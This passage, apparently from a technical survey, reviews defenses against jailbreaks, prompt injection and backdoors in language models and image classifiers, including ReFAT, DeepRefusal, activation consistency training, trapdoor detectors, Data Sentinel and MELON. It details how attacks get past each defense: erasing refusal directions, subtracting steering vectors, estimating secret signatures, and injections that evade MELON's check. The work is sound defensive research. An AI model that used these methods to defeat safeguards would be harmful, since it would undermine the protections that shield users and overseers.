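However, the protection covers only the set S. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded the limit used in training. Athalye and colleagues also note that training on changes capped per pixel gives only limited protection against changes capped by a different measure. An attacker might, for example, change a few pixels a lot instead of changing every pixel a little. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites several later studies in which classifiers mainly resisted the kinds of attack they had trained on.

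### Choosing the attacks for a language model

The set S has a natural meaning for images because an attacker who alters a photograph usually wants it to look unchanged. A jailbreak can be any text, so a developer who wants to train a language model this way has to decide which attacks to generate. The main methods differ mostly in that choice.

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024 along with HarmBench, is the closest to the original recipe. It maintains a pool of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, keeps optimizing the suffixes against the model as it learns, and trains the model to refuse. Searching over text is slow because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* that R2D2 runs the model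 2,566 times for every time ordinary refusal training runs it.

R2D2 learned to resist suffixes on some models, but a different attack defeated it. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion adapted the prompt to each model and reported success on every request they tried. R2D2 was especially sensitive to prompts containing worked examples.

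Two other methods avoid the search over text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. *Continuous adversarial training* uses gradients to find small changes to these numbers that make a harmful answer likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. *Latent adversarial training* does the same with the activations at later layers. The simulated attacker is stronger than a real one in one respect, because there may be no text that would produce the changed activations. Both methods run the model about 11 times per step instead of thousands.

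Circuit Breakers fine-tunes a model on a fixed collection of harmful material so that its activations move into an unrelated part of the activation space, according to *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026). The model then tends to produce gibberish instead of a harmful answer. Like latent adversarial training, Circuit Breakers works on activations, but its collection doesn't change in response to the model, so there is no inner maximum. This makes it closer to training on prepared examples than to the min-max form, so its complete failure against the reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues is little evidence about the value of generating attacks during training.

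OpenAI's training against GPT-Red is nearer to the original idea, because the attacker and the defending models improved together.

### ReFAT: learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues found a much cheaper way to simulate an attack. Their method, Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), rests on the hypothesis that most jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction. If so, a trainer can skip the search for jailbreaks and simply erase the direction:

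1. Compute the refusal direction r at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Repeat this every four training steps, because r moves as the model changes.
2. Give the model a harmful request and, with probability p, erase r from its activations.
3. Train the model to refuse in either case.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests normally.

For a harmful request x with refusal y′, and a harmless request b with a good answer g, the training minimizes the average of

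−p log π(y′ | x, r erased) − (1 − p) log π(y′ | x) − log π(g | b)

where π is the probability the model assigns to a reply. Nothing is erased once training ends. The model has had to find other signs that a request is harmful, so an attacker who removes the most obvious one should gain less.

To test the hypothesis, Yu and colleagues collected successful jailbreaks using adversarial suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten prompts. They measured how each of the four kinds shifted the model's average activations compared with the plain request. All four shifts pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. They then reran the jailbreaks while holding the activations' component along that direction at its usual value for harmful requests, and the attacks almost stopped working.

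The second experiment is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it could stop a jailbreak that worked in some other way. The measured shifts are better evidence, but they are averages, and individual attacks may work differently.

Yu and colleagues also argue that erasing the refusal direction, r, is close to the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. They compared it with 99 random directions of the same size, and the refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely affects any particular behavior, so this comparison doesn't show that an optimized attack couldn't do more damage.

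The table gives attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automated judges. The last attack for each model erases the refusal direction.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, suffixes | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, direction erased | Mistral 7B, suffixes | Mistral 7B, PAIR | Mistral 7B, direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
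| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% |
| Continuous | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| Latent | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

ReFAT's lead against erasure is unsurprising, since its training included that attack. Its results against PAIR are more interesting, because its training included no rewritten prompts, yet it resisted them better than any other method. Continuous adversarial training gave no such benefit on Mistral, where PAIR succeeded against it slightly more often than against ordinary refusal training. ReFAT needed only 1.5 times as many runs of the model as ordinary training.

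Some suffixes still succeeded by moving the model into another style of language. It answered in Italian in one case and in heavy slang in another. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, which may not capture how the model recognizes harm in other contexts. They ran the existing attacks with default settings. They didn't test forced openings, the removal of several directions at once, or an attacker who searches for such contexts.

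### DeepRefusal and a stronger version of the same attack

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended ReFAT's approach to cover forced openings. Its method, DeepRefusal, picks a single refusal direction before training and keeps it throughout. To qualify, a direction must make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when erased.

During training, each layer and each token is selected at random, and the direction is erased only where both the layer and the token are selected. If each has a one-half chance of selection, this erases the direction at about a quarter of all positions, in a new pattern every time. The model therefore can't rely on any one layer or token to recognize a harmful request. Some training examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and teach the model to switch to a refusal, much as Qi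 and colleagues had done.

On Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of erasing the refusal direction from 92.5% to 0.2%. This attack was adapted to the defense because it used a direction computed on the DeepRefusal-trained model itself. Xie and colleagues also tried several other ways of building the direction, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. The protection was much weaker on Llama 2 7B, where erasure still worked on 36.9% of requests.

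Xie and colleagues also tried a version that keeps recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Erasing the direction beat that version 75.8% of the time, compared with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues had reported for ReFAT on the same base model. One possible reason is that Xie and colleagues used a stronger attack. It beat the undefended model 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Yu and colleagues' attack, though the requests and the judges differed too. If so, ReFAT may have been trained against a weak form of its own attack, the same mistake made with thermometer encoding.

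But Xie and colleagues tested a variant of ReFAT, and something else may have gone wrong with it. It failed against 76.2% of forced openings, even though its training presumably included them. They say that recomputed directions were unstable in their experiments.

### Making refusal harder to erase

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse even when the one direction that refusal depends on is removed. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes the dependence on a single direction partly to how refusals begin.

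When a model learns to start a refusal with a given word, training pushes its final activations toward the numbers that represent that word. If nearly every refusal in the training data starts with "I", nearly every example pushes the same way. Labunets measures the spread of the opening words with a quantity called stable rank, which in this case is

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common word)

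The measure equals 1 when all refusals start alike and 16 when 16 openings are equally common. The same measure was between about 1 and 3 for the activations behind refusal in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, which means that refusal was concentrated in very few directions.

Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different first words for the refusals. Labunets compared the copies at the point in training where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Erasing a single direction removed less of the refusal in copies trained with more varied first words.

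This training addresses the same weakness through a change to the data that adds almost no overhead. It isn't adversarial training, because it uses no attacks. The result is early and comes from one small model. An attacker could respond by erasing several directions, which Labunets did not test, and a text-only attacker might not be affected.

### Activation consistency training and a trained attacker

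Shah and colleagues tested a defense on newer models that reason before answering. Irpan and colleagues had introduced it in 2025 as *activation consistency training* (ACT). It uses pairs of prompts: a plain request, and the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. Both end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which close the user's turn and open the model's. ACT trains the model so that its activations at those tokens are the same for both prompts:

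L = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is an activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the corresponding activation in the original model. The original model already refuses most plain harmful requests, so a model that reaches the same internal state on the disguised version should refuse that too. For prompt injection, the plain prompt contains clean data and the wrapped prompt adds an injected instruction.

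The training pairs are prepared in advance, with only about 100 per model for jailbreaks, mostly generated with PAIR. Because the image experiments suggest that such a defense would be brittle, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. The jailbreak attacker had 40 attempts per request, with feedback on its earlier attempts, and the injection attacker had 8. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against ACT.

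| Model | Jailbreaks, prepared | Jailbreaks, trained attacker | Injections, prepared | Injections, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.5% | 1% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% | 0% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4% | 14% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.2% | 33% | 2.0% | 96.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0% | 34.2% | 49.5% |

Against undefended models, the trained attackers succeeded at least 88% of the time. The jailbreak results are therefore impressive, while the injection results show the usual collapse. On Qwen3 8B, prepared injections hardly ever worked, and the trained attacker succeeded on more than half of the cases. (The figures for prepared injections are averages over single attempts, which accounts for some of the gap.)

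The test may have made the jailbreak attacker's task unnecessarily hard, because the attacker started from examples in the style of PAIR, which ACT had also trained on, and practiced on only 15 requests. Its failure shows that ACT resists new jailbreaks of a familiar kind, including ones tailored to the model. An attacker starting from a different kind of prompt could do better, and Shah and colleagues note that they did not test attacks that use the model's gradients.

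They compared ACT with training on outputs, which uses the same pairs but teaches the model to write the answer it would have given to the plain prompt. On Qwen3 8B, the trained attacker beat the model trained on outputs on 30% of jailbreak requests and 94.4% of injections. The difference suggests that both the number of prepared attacks and what the model learns from them matter.

ACT's protection did carry over to one attack that wasn't used in training. Shah and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to comply. All five ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models trained on outputs followed the planted reasoning. The Qwen3 8B ACT model refused all 82 test requests even when its reply already contained the first sentence of a harmful answer.

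An attacker who can edit activations can undo much of ACT's protection. Shah and colleagues computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's. Adding the vector to the original Qwen3 8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made that model comply with most of them. Of the other models tested, only the smaller Qwen model showed an equally clear effect. These results show that a trained defense can end up stored in a direction that an attacker can subtract, even when the developer never added a vector. Unlike ACT, ReFAT and DeepRefusal train against that possibility.

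### How far the gains carry over

Xie and colleagues ran several kinds of attack on versions of Llama 3 8B trained in different ways, so their results show how far protection extends from one kind of attack to another. The third column covers CodeAttack, which hides a request inside a programming task and was not used in any of the training methods. The last column shows how often each version refused harmless questions that sound risky.

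| Training | Suffixes | CodeAttack | Direction erased | Forced opening | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24.0% | 87.1% | 92.5% | 86.8% | not reported |
| Ordinary refusal training | 62.0% | 58.8% | 83.5% | 82.7% | 39.5% |
| Refusal after harmful openings | 50.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.0% | 49.2% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
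| Circuit Breakers | 0.0% | 45.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 16.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 29.0% |

Training on harmful openings stopped forced openings but did little against other attacks. Latent adversarial training generalized to suffixes and forced openings, but it barely affected an attacker who erased the refusal direction. Although this method trains on altered activations, its search for harmful alterations can evidently miss that one.

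Circuit Breakers appears to resist erasure, but only when the attacker uses a direction computed on the defended model. Erasure using a direction from the original Llama 3, which anyone can download, succeeded 48.0% of the time. An attacker who adapts to a defense can therefore do worse than one who ignores it, so tests should include both kinds of attacker.

DeepRefusal held CodeAttack, an unfamiliar attack, to a 0.2% success rate on one model. On Mistral 7B, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 86.5% to 73.5%, while Circuit Breakers held it to 15.4%. How well protection carries over to unfamiliar attacks therefore seems to depend heavily on the model. The CodeAttack prompts were also written in advance, and none of these experiments repeats the test that broke R2D2, in which the attacker looks for whatever kind of prompt the particular model handles worst.

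The gains from adversarial training extend beyond the attacks used in training, most reliably to attacks that affect the model in a similar way. Work on images has found the same pattern.

### The cost in harmless requests refused

DeepRefusal's developers varied the chance p that each coin comes up heads, which shows what extra protection costs on Llama 3 8B:

| p | Suffixes | Direction erased | Harmless questions refused |
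|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The direction is erased at a position only when two independent random draws, each with probability p, both succeed. At p = 0.3, this happens at only 9% of positions, and the model apparently learns to read the direction from the rest. Almost all of the protection against erasure appears between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, and over that range the model refuses 5 more of every 100 harmless questions. Raising p above 0.5 stops hardly any more attacks and brings refusals of harmless questions to roughly double their starting level.

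ReFAT seems to have caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than R2D2. Llama 3 answered 97.2% of risky-sounding harmless questions before ReFAT training and 97.6% after it. Mistral fell from 92.4% to 88.4% with ReFAT, and to 80.0% with R2D2. For ACT, Shah and colleagues instead used exam questions to measure general knowledge, and accuracy fell by 3 to 8 percentage points in the jailbreak tests. Those questions wouldn't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

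In Xie and colleagues' comparison, Circuit Breakers led to the fewest refusals of harmless questions on three of the four models. The exception was Mistral, which refused 27.0% of these questions with Circuit Breakers and 8.5% with DeepRefusal. Xie and colleagues also report that Circuit Breakers cut Llama 3's accuracy on school mathematics from 75.44% to 42.84%. However, the same table lists identical mathematics and general-knowledge scores for Mistral with Circuit Breakers, so the Llama 3 scores with Circuit Breakers are probably a copying error.

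The low refusal rates for ReFAT and DeepRefusal may also understate how often the models would refuse harmless requests in actual use. Both methods' training data included examples from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and over-refusal was measured on other questions from the same collection. The models may refuse more often when users phrase harmless requests in ways that no such collection covers.

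## Defenses that depend on secrecy or on the attacker not responding

Some defenses built from attack techniques plant a weakness, run a hidden test or alter a picture, and they work only if the attacker doesn't know about them or can't respond. Adversarial training is also built from attacks, but it doesn't require the developer to hide anything.

Cryptographers judge such assumptions by *Kerckhoffs's principle*. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, which should be easy to remember and change. Defenders can still rely on secrets under this principle, but those secrets should be small and replaceable. An army can replace a stolen key the same day, but if its security depends on nobody knowing how its cipher machine works, it has to build new machines after a blueprint is stolen.

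A secret works as a key only if the defender can replace it easily, the attacker cannot work it out from the rest of the system, and the attacker cannot succeed without it. A good cipher meets the last condition because there is no practical way to read the message without the key. A secret that protects a model may not meet it, because an attacker who wants the model to behave in a certain way may have many ways to get that result without the secret.

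Few of the attack-derived defenses discussed so far have anything like a key. A hidden random choice between two defenses is a very small key, which the software replaces with every request. PAT's optimized prefix could also count as a key, since adversarial suffixes succeeded far more often once the attacker knew the prefix, and a developer can run the search again to get a new one. CounterSteer's vector would make a poor key because anyone can recreate it from the published method. However, optimized suffixes rarely succeeded even when the attacker had the exact vector.

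### Trapdoors in image classifiers

In a *backdoor attack*, an attacker adds a small pattern to some of a model's training images and gives them all the same false label. The model learns to give that label to any image with the pattern. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, used this technique for defense by planting a different pattern, called a trapdoor, for each label. An attacker who searches for a small change that makes the classifier label an image "dog" will probably find the trapdoor for "dog", because it is easier to find than the classifier's natural weaknesses.

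The defender then looks for images that resemble the trapdoor inside the model. If h(x) is the model's activations for image x and Δ is the trapdoor, the trapdoor's signature is

S = average of h(x + Δ)

The detector rejects an image if the cosine similarity between the activations it produces and S exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images, the detector caught at least 94% of the images produced by each of six standard attacks. Adding the trapdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about one percentage point.

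Shan and colleagues assumed an attacker might have the whole classifier but not the detector. If the detector leaked, the defender could reset it and the trapdoors. Replacing a trapdoor requires retraining the classifier, so it takes longer than changing a key.

After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that he broke the basic version in two and a half hours. His attack changed each image until the classifier mislabeled it, while also moving the activations away from S. The detector caught none of the attacks when set to flag 10% of ordinary images.

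Carlini also broke the defense without knowing S. Ordinary attacks on the classifier produce images whose activations resemble the signature, since attracting attacks is the trapdoor's purpose. An attacker can therefore run an ordinary attack on many images and average the results:

estimate of S = average of h(attacked images)

Anyone who has the classifier can estimate the trapdoor's signature, so the signature can't work as a secret key. The estimate should get better the more reliably the trapdoor attracts attacks.

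Shan and colleagues included Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and acknowledged that the attacks broke the basic defense. They also proposed computing the signature from a random 5% of the model's neurons. The defender can easily change this selection, so it is much closer to a real key. On handwritten digits, sampling neurons this way cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the trapdoor from nearly 90% to 40%. Shan and colleagues described the results as preliminary and called for stronger attacks and better mitigations.

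Within a year, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) presented a stronger attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* and tested it on a version of the defense that used random neurons. The attack always succeeded when the detector flagged 5% of ordinary images, and at least 92% of the time even when the detector flagged half of them. But because they gave the attacker full access to the detector, a harsher test than Kerckhoffs's principle requires, the result doesn't show how well the defense works while the choice of neurons stays secret. The best evidence on that is the 40% that Shan and colleagues measured, which is still too high for the defense to be reliable.

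Carlini's estimate of S is one of the clearest signs of inherited fragility in any of these defenses, because it uses the trapdoor's own effect to defeat it. But Bryniarski and colleagues used the same method to beat three other detectors that had no trapdoors, and all three then did worse than random guessing. Detectors without the trapdoor's particular weakness therefore did no better against a well-informed attacker.

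### Decoy answers from language models

A decoy can also work without being secret. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models so that successful jailbreaks would tend to produce useless decoy answers. Automated attackers use a second model, the judge, to decide whether each attempt worked. Many judges respond more to an answer's tone and subject than to its usability. Four common judges flagged between 84% and 95% of the decoys as harmful, almost as high a share as for real harmful answers. Human readers rated the decoys' usability 1.50 out of 4, compared with 3.38 for the real answers.

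The training makes both kinds of answer less likely, but it also teaches the model to prefer the decoy. For a request x with decoy answer y₁ and harmful answer y₂, it minimizes

−log σ( β [ s(y₁ | x) − s(y₂ | x) − m ] )

Here s is the average log-probability per token, and m is the margin by which the decoy should win. σ and β have the same roles as in Meta-SecAlign's training.

Simko and colleagues added decoys to two defenses, Circuit Breakers and a simpler penalty on harmful answers, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each modified defense. The table shows the average attack success rate across four judges and the rate from the one judge told to look for usable instructions and reject decoys.

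| Model and defense | Four judges, no decoys | Four judges, decoys | Usable answers, no decoys | Usable answers, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, penalty | 78.6% | 59.9% | 58.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 47.4% | 54.6% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, penalty | 74.0% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 72.8% | 55.1% | 44.4% | 8.3% |

Decoys helped against an attacker who could adapt in three of the four cases. In the fourth, they weakened Circuit Breakers on Llama, possibly because Simko and colleagues had chosen the training settings using a different kind of attack.

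An attacker who knows about the decoys can use a better judge or read the answers. The human readers easily told the decoys from real answers and rated the decoys as making far less sense. The defense therefore makes attacks harder to automate but doesn't depend on the attacker staying fooled. It helped less consistently in a test where the attacker could write directly into the model's internal representation of the prompt and had trained on a large set of usable harmful answers.

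### A secret prompt that protects a fine-tuned model

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, and a customer can use this to remove the model's safety training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, proposed planting a protective backdoor during fine-tuning. The company adds 11 examples of refusals to the customer's data, each preceded by a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. After fine-tuning, the company's software puts the same tokens in front of every request.

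If k is the secret prompt, s the ordinary system prompt, u a user's message and a the answer, training minimizes

sum over the customer's examples of −log π(a | s, u) + sum over the refusals of −log π(a | k ⊕ s, u)

The harmful examples never contain k and the refusals always do, so the model learns to associate k with refusing. The customer's harmful examples may even strengthen this association by showing how the model behaves without k.

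The table shows how often the models answered harmful questions without using a refusal phrase. In the first two columns, the customer uploaded 100 harmful examples. In the last, the customer mixed them with 1,000 ordinary examples of summarizing conversations.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful examples | 3.27% | 5.45% | 6.55% |
| Harmful examples, no defense | 94.91% | 75.64% | 72.00% |
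| 11 refusals without the secret prompt | 34.91% | 60.00% | 22.55% |
| 11 refusals with the secret prompt | 3.64% | 14.91% | 10.55% |

The secret prompt clearly adds something beyond the refusals. It also doesn't seem to reduce the model's general ability, since scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the attacked model without the defense.

Wang and colleagues made their prompt from random tokens because a customer might guess a meaningful one and train the model to ignore it. A company could also easily choose new tokens for every customer's training run. But the model reads the tokens with every request, and Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, describe attacks that get a model to reveal its instructions. A leaked prompt would be most useful to a customer who could train the model again, so the company shouldn't reuse it.

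The company's control of the prompt matters as much as the secret. A user who learns the tokens still can't stop the software from adding them. When Wang and colleagues left the tokens out, the Llama 2 model answered 26.18% of the harmful questions, so anyone with the weights could escape much of the protection without knowing the secret. Both attacks they tested came from earlier research, and neither used training data designed to defeat this defense.

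In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same mechanism to other purposes, such as unlocking medical answers for authorized users. They prefer triggers that people can understand, such as a "safety mode" label. An attacker gains nothing by learning a phrase that makes the model refuse, but a phrase that unlocks restricted answers works for anyone who knows it and can write where the model expects it. Because the model learned the phrase in training, the provider would have to retrain it to change the phrase.

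### Hidden tests for prompt injection

Data Sentinel detects injections by using a model's weakness to them. Before the main model reads untrusted data, the software sends the data to a separate detection model, preceded by an instruction to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the data probably included an instruction that distracted the detection model, so the software rejects the data.

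An ordinary model sometimes ignores an injection and repeats the key anyway, so Liu and colleagues trained the detection model to be more vulnerable. Their training alternates between optimizing injections that mislead the main model but still let the detection model repeat the key, and training the detection model to follow those injections. In their tests of nine existing attacks, Data Sentinel missed at most 7% of the contaminated data and almost never flagged clean data.

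Data Sentinel follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows both models' weights and the wording of the test, but not the key, which the software can draw at random. Nasr and colleagues still got past the defense every time. Their attacker didn't need to know the key, because the detection model writes out the key whenever the planted text fails to distract it. The attacker only had to find text that redirected the main model without distracting the detection model. One successful example redefined the terms of the user's task rather than telling the model to abandon the task.

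Changing the key more often or making it longer wouldn't have helped. The key stops an attacker from faking the correct reply, but the attack made the detection model produce that reply itself.

*MELON* (2025) keeps a procedure secret rather than a key. It runs a tool-using agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a neutral task that normally needs no tools. In the second run, MELON gives the agent all the tool outputs so far and stores any tool calls it makes. If the agent tries to make one of the same calls in the normal run, the call probably came from an instruction in the data, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

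Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some messages, and one message contains an instruction to invite a stranger to the channel. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once without it, and detects the injection if the agent sends the invitation both times. But if the planted text works only alongside the user's real request, the agent won't send the invitation in the second run, and MELON will let the attack through.

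Keeping MELON's procedure secret helps only a little. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how MELON works. It succeeded because some of its injections happened to work only in the normal run. An attacker who knew the procedure reached 95% by writing injections that behaved differently in the two runs.

Varying the neutral task so that attackers can't predict it might stop injections written to recognize one particular task. It wouldn't stop injections that depend on the user's real request, because the second run never includes that request.

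Hidden tests may work better when the attacker has to act first. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes BEAT, a defense for models that someone has secretly trained to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appears. The defender combines the user's input with a probe, which is a harmful request the model would normally refuse. If the model doesn't refuse, the input probably contains the trigger.

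BEAT failed when the attacker knew the probe and had trained the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger was present. Its detection score was 42% against this attack, below the 50% expected from chance, and 99.69% against another adaptive attack. BEAT's developers replied that the test was unrealistic because a defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random.

That reply is stronger than it would be for MELON because the attacker has to finish corrupting the model before the defender picks a probe. To evade every probe, the attacker would need a model that refuses a wide range of harmful requests when the trigger is present, but the trigger is meant to make the model answer such requests. An attacker might still make the model treat probes differently from real requests, so the defense needs a test with probes the attacker hasn't seen.

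### Protection that nobody can update

Fawkes and LowKey make small changes, often called cloaks, to a person's photographs before the person posts them online. If a company collects the cloaked photographs and trains a face-recognition model on them, the model should fail to recognize the person in unaltered photographs. This is data poisoning used to protect privacy, with the company in the attacker's role.

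Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that once a company has copied a picture, its owner can't improve the cloak. That cloak then has to fool every model the company might train later, including models trained to resist that kind of cloak. The company doesn't have to study the cloak, since it can keep the pictures and wait for face recognition to improve. The researchers evaluated both systems and concluded that cloaks give a false sense of security. By then, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

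Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that someone develops a model that defeats a given cloak. The chance that a picture is still protected after five years is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If a server's defense had the same 20% chance of failing each year and its developer fixed each failure within a month, the server would be exposed for about one month in those five years. The cloaked picture would stay exposed from the first failure onward, however quickly the cloak's developers released a better version, because the new version would protect only pictures that people hadn't yet posted.

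A cloak could still be worthwhile if someone needs protection for only a short time, or if the company has no reason to look for old pictures. But a face changes slowly, so an old photograph can remain useful for years. Glaze, which alters digital art so that image generators can't easily copy the artist's style, has the same problem because artists can't update the copies of a protected painting that other people have saved.

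Mantis, which uses prompt injection against automated hackers, doesn't have this problem. It sets up decoy services that look easy to break into and hides instructions in their responses. If a language model is running the attack, it reads those instructions and may follow them instead of continuing. The operator can rewrite the instructions at any time, even between intruders.

But the intruder also controls the agent that reads Mantis's injections, and can switch to a more resistant model or restrict what the agent does in response to text from a target. Progress in defending ordinary agents against injection is therefore likely to make Mantis less effective. Its operators would probably also need to keep revising the injections, since revised injections did far better than fixed ones in the *BrowseSafe++* tests. The attacker in those tests could try many times on each task, though, and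 an intruder who visits a decoy once gives the operators far less to learn from.

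## What adaptive evaluations can and cannot show

Whether developers start from an attack or from a plain reminder, the evidence for their defense usually takes the same form: someone attacks it and counts the successes. Write A for all the attacks open to someone with a given access and budget, T for the ones researchers tried, and s(a) for the success rate of attack a. Since T is only part of A,

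max over a in T of s(a) ≤ max over a in A of s(a)

A study measures how well the attacks it tests work, but a claim of robustness covers every attack an adversary could use. One successful attack can therefore refute the claim, while failed attacks cannot prove it, however many are tried. A refutation applies only to attackers with the same access as the one in the study.

A failed attack is better evidence that a defense is sound if the attack was likely to find a flaw. Suppose a defense has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. If an attack would find such a flaw 90% of the time, its failure raises the chance that the defense is sound from 50% to 91%. If it would find the flaw only 20% of the time, its failure raises the chance to just 56%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken."

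Circuit Breakers shows how misleading a weak attack can be. Its original evaluation included an attack on the model's embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler later made three changes to that attack and succeeded every time on both released models, according to Derya and Sunar.

### Telling a strong defense from a weak attack

The simplest check is to run the attack on the same model without the defense. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) dropped two well-known sets of harmful requests because their undefended models answered only 0.7% and 2.2% of the requests, which would have made any defense look good.

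An attack can pass this check and still be badly suited to the defended model. SmoothLLM sends a model several randomly altered copies of each prompt and goes with the majority of the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that suffixes optimized against SmoothLLM did no better than suffixes optimized against an undefended model. Perhaps SmoothLLM has no weakness that this kind of attack can exploit, or the random changes may have kept the optimizer from finding one, much as hidden gradients did in attacks on image classifiers.

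Researchers should also plot success against the attacker's budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final success rate is only a lower bound. A flat curve is better evidence, but it may only reflect the limits of that attack method. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues usually leveled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet people found attacks in every scenario where it had failed.

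The attacker's score has to measure the failure that matters. In one run against StruQ, Nasr and colleagues let the attacking model choose the phrase that the target had to print. It learned to repeat a string 50 times, which made the target likely to echo it but revealed nothing about the defense. A score can also be too narrow. CounterSteer's gradient search looked for immediate tool calls, but real compromises came after some reasoning.

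Finally, a test should include several kinds of attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends testing a defense with attacks held back from its development and with new attacks on the finished defense. The held-back attacks show how far the protection generalizes, and the new ones show whether the defense has created new weaknesses.

### People, programs and repeated attempts

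Nasr and colleagues could compare people with their search attack in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison was uneven, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

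The 100% result shows that weaknesses existed, but it doesn't show that a typical person attacks better than a program. Automated attackers have also improved since then. GPT-Red found far more working injections than human testers did in a replica of an earlier contest.

Even fairly simple adaptation had already defeated many defenses. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight agent defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%.

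*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much repeated attempts matter. In one of its 21 scenarios, a model decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes a rebuttal that claims false authority. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, but the defending model does not.

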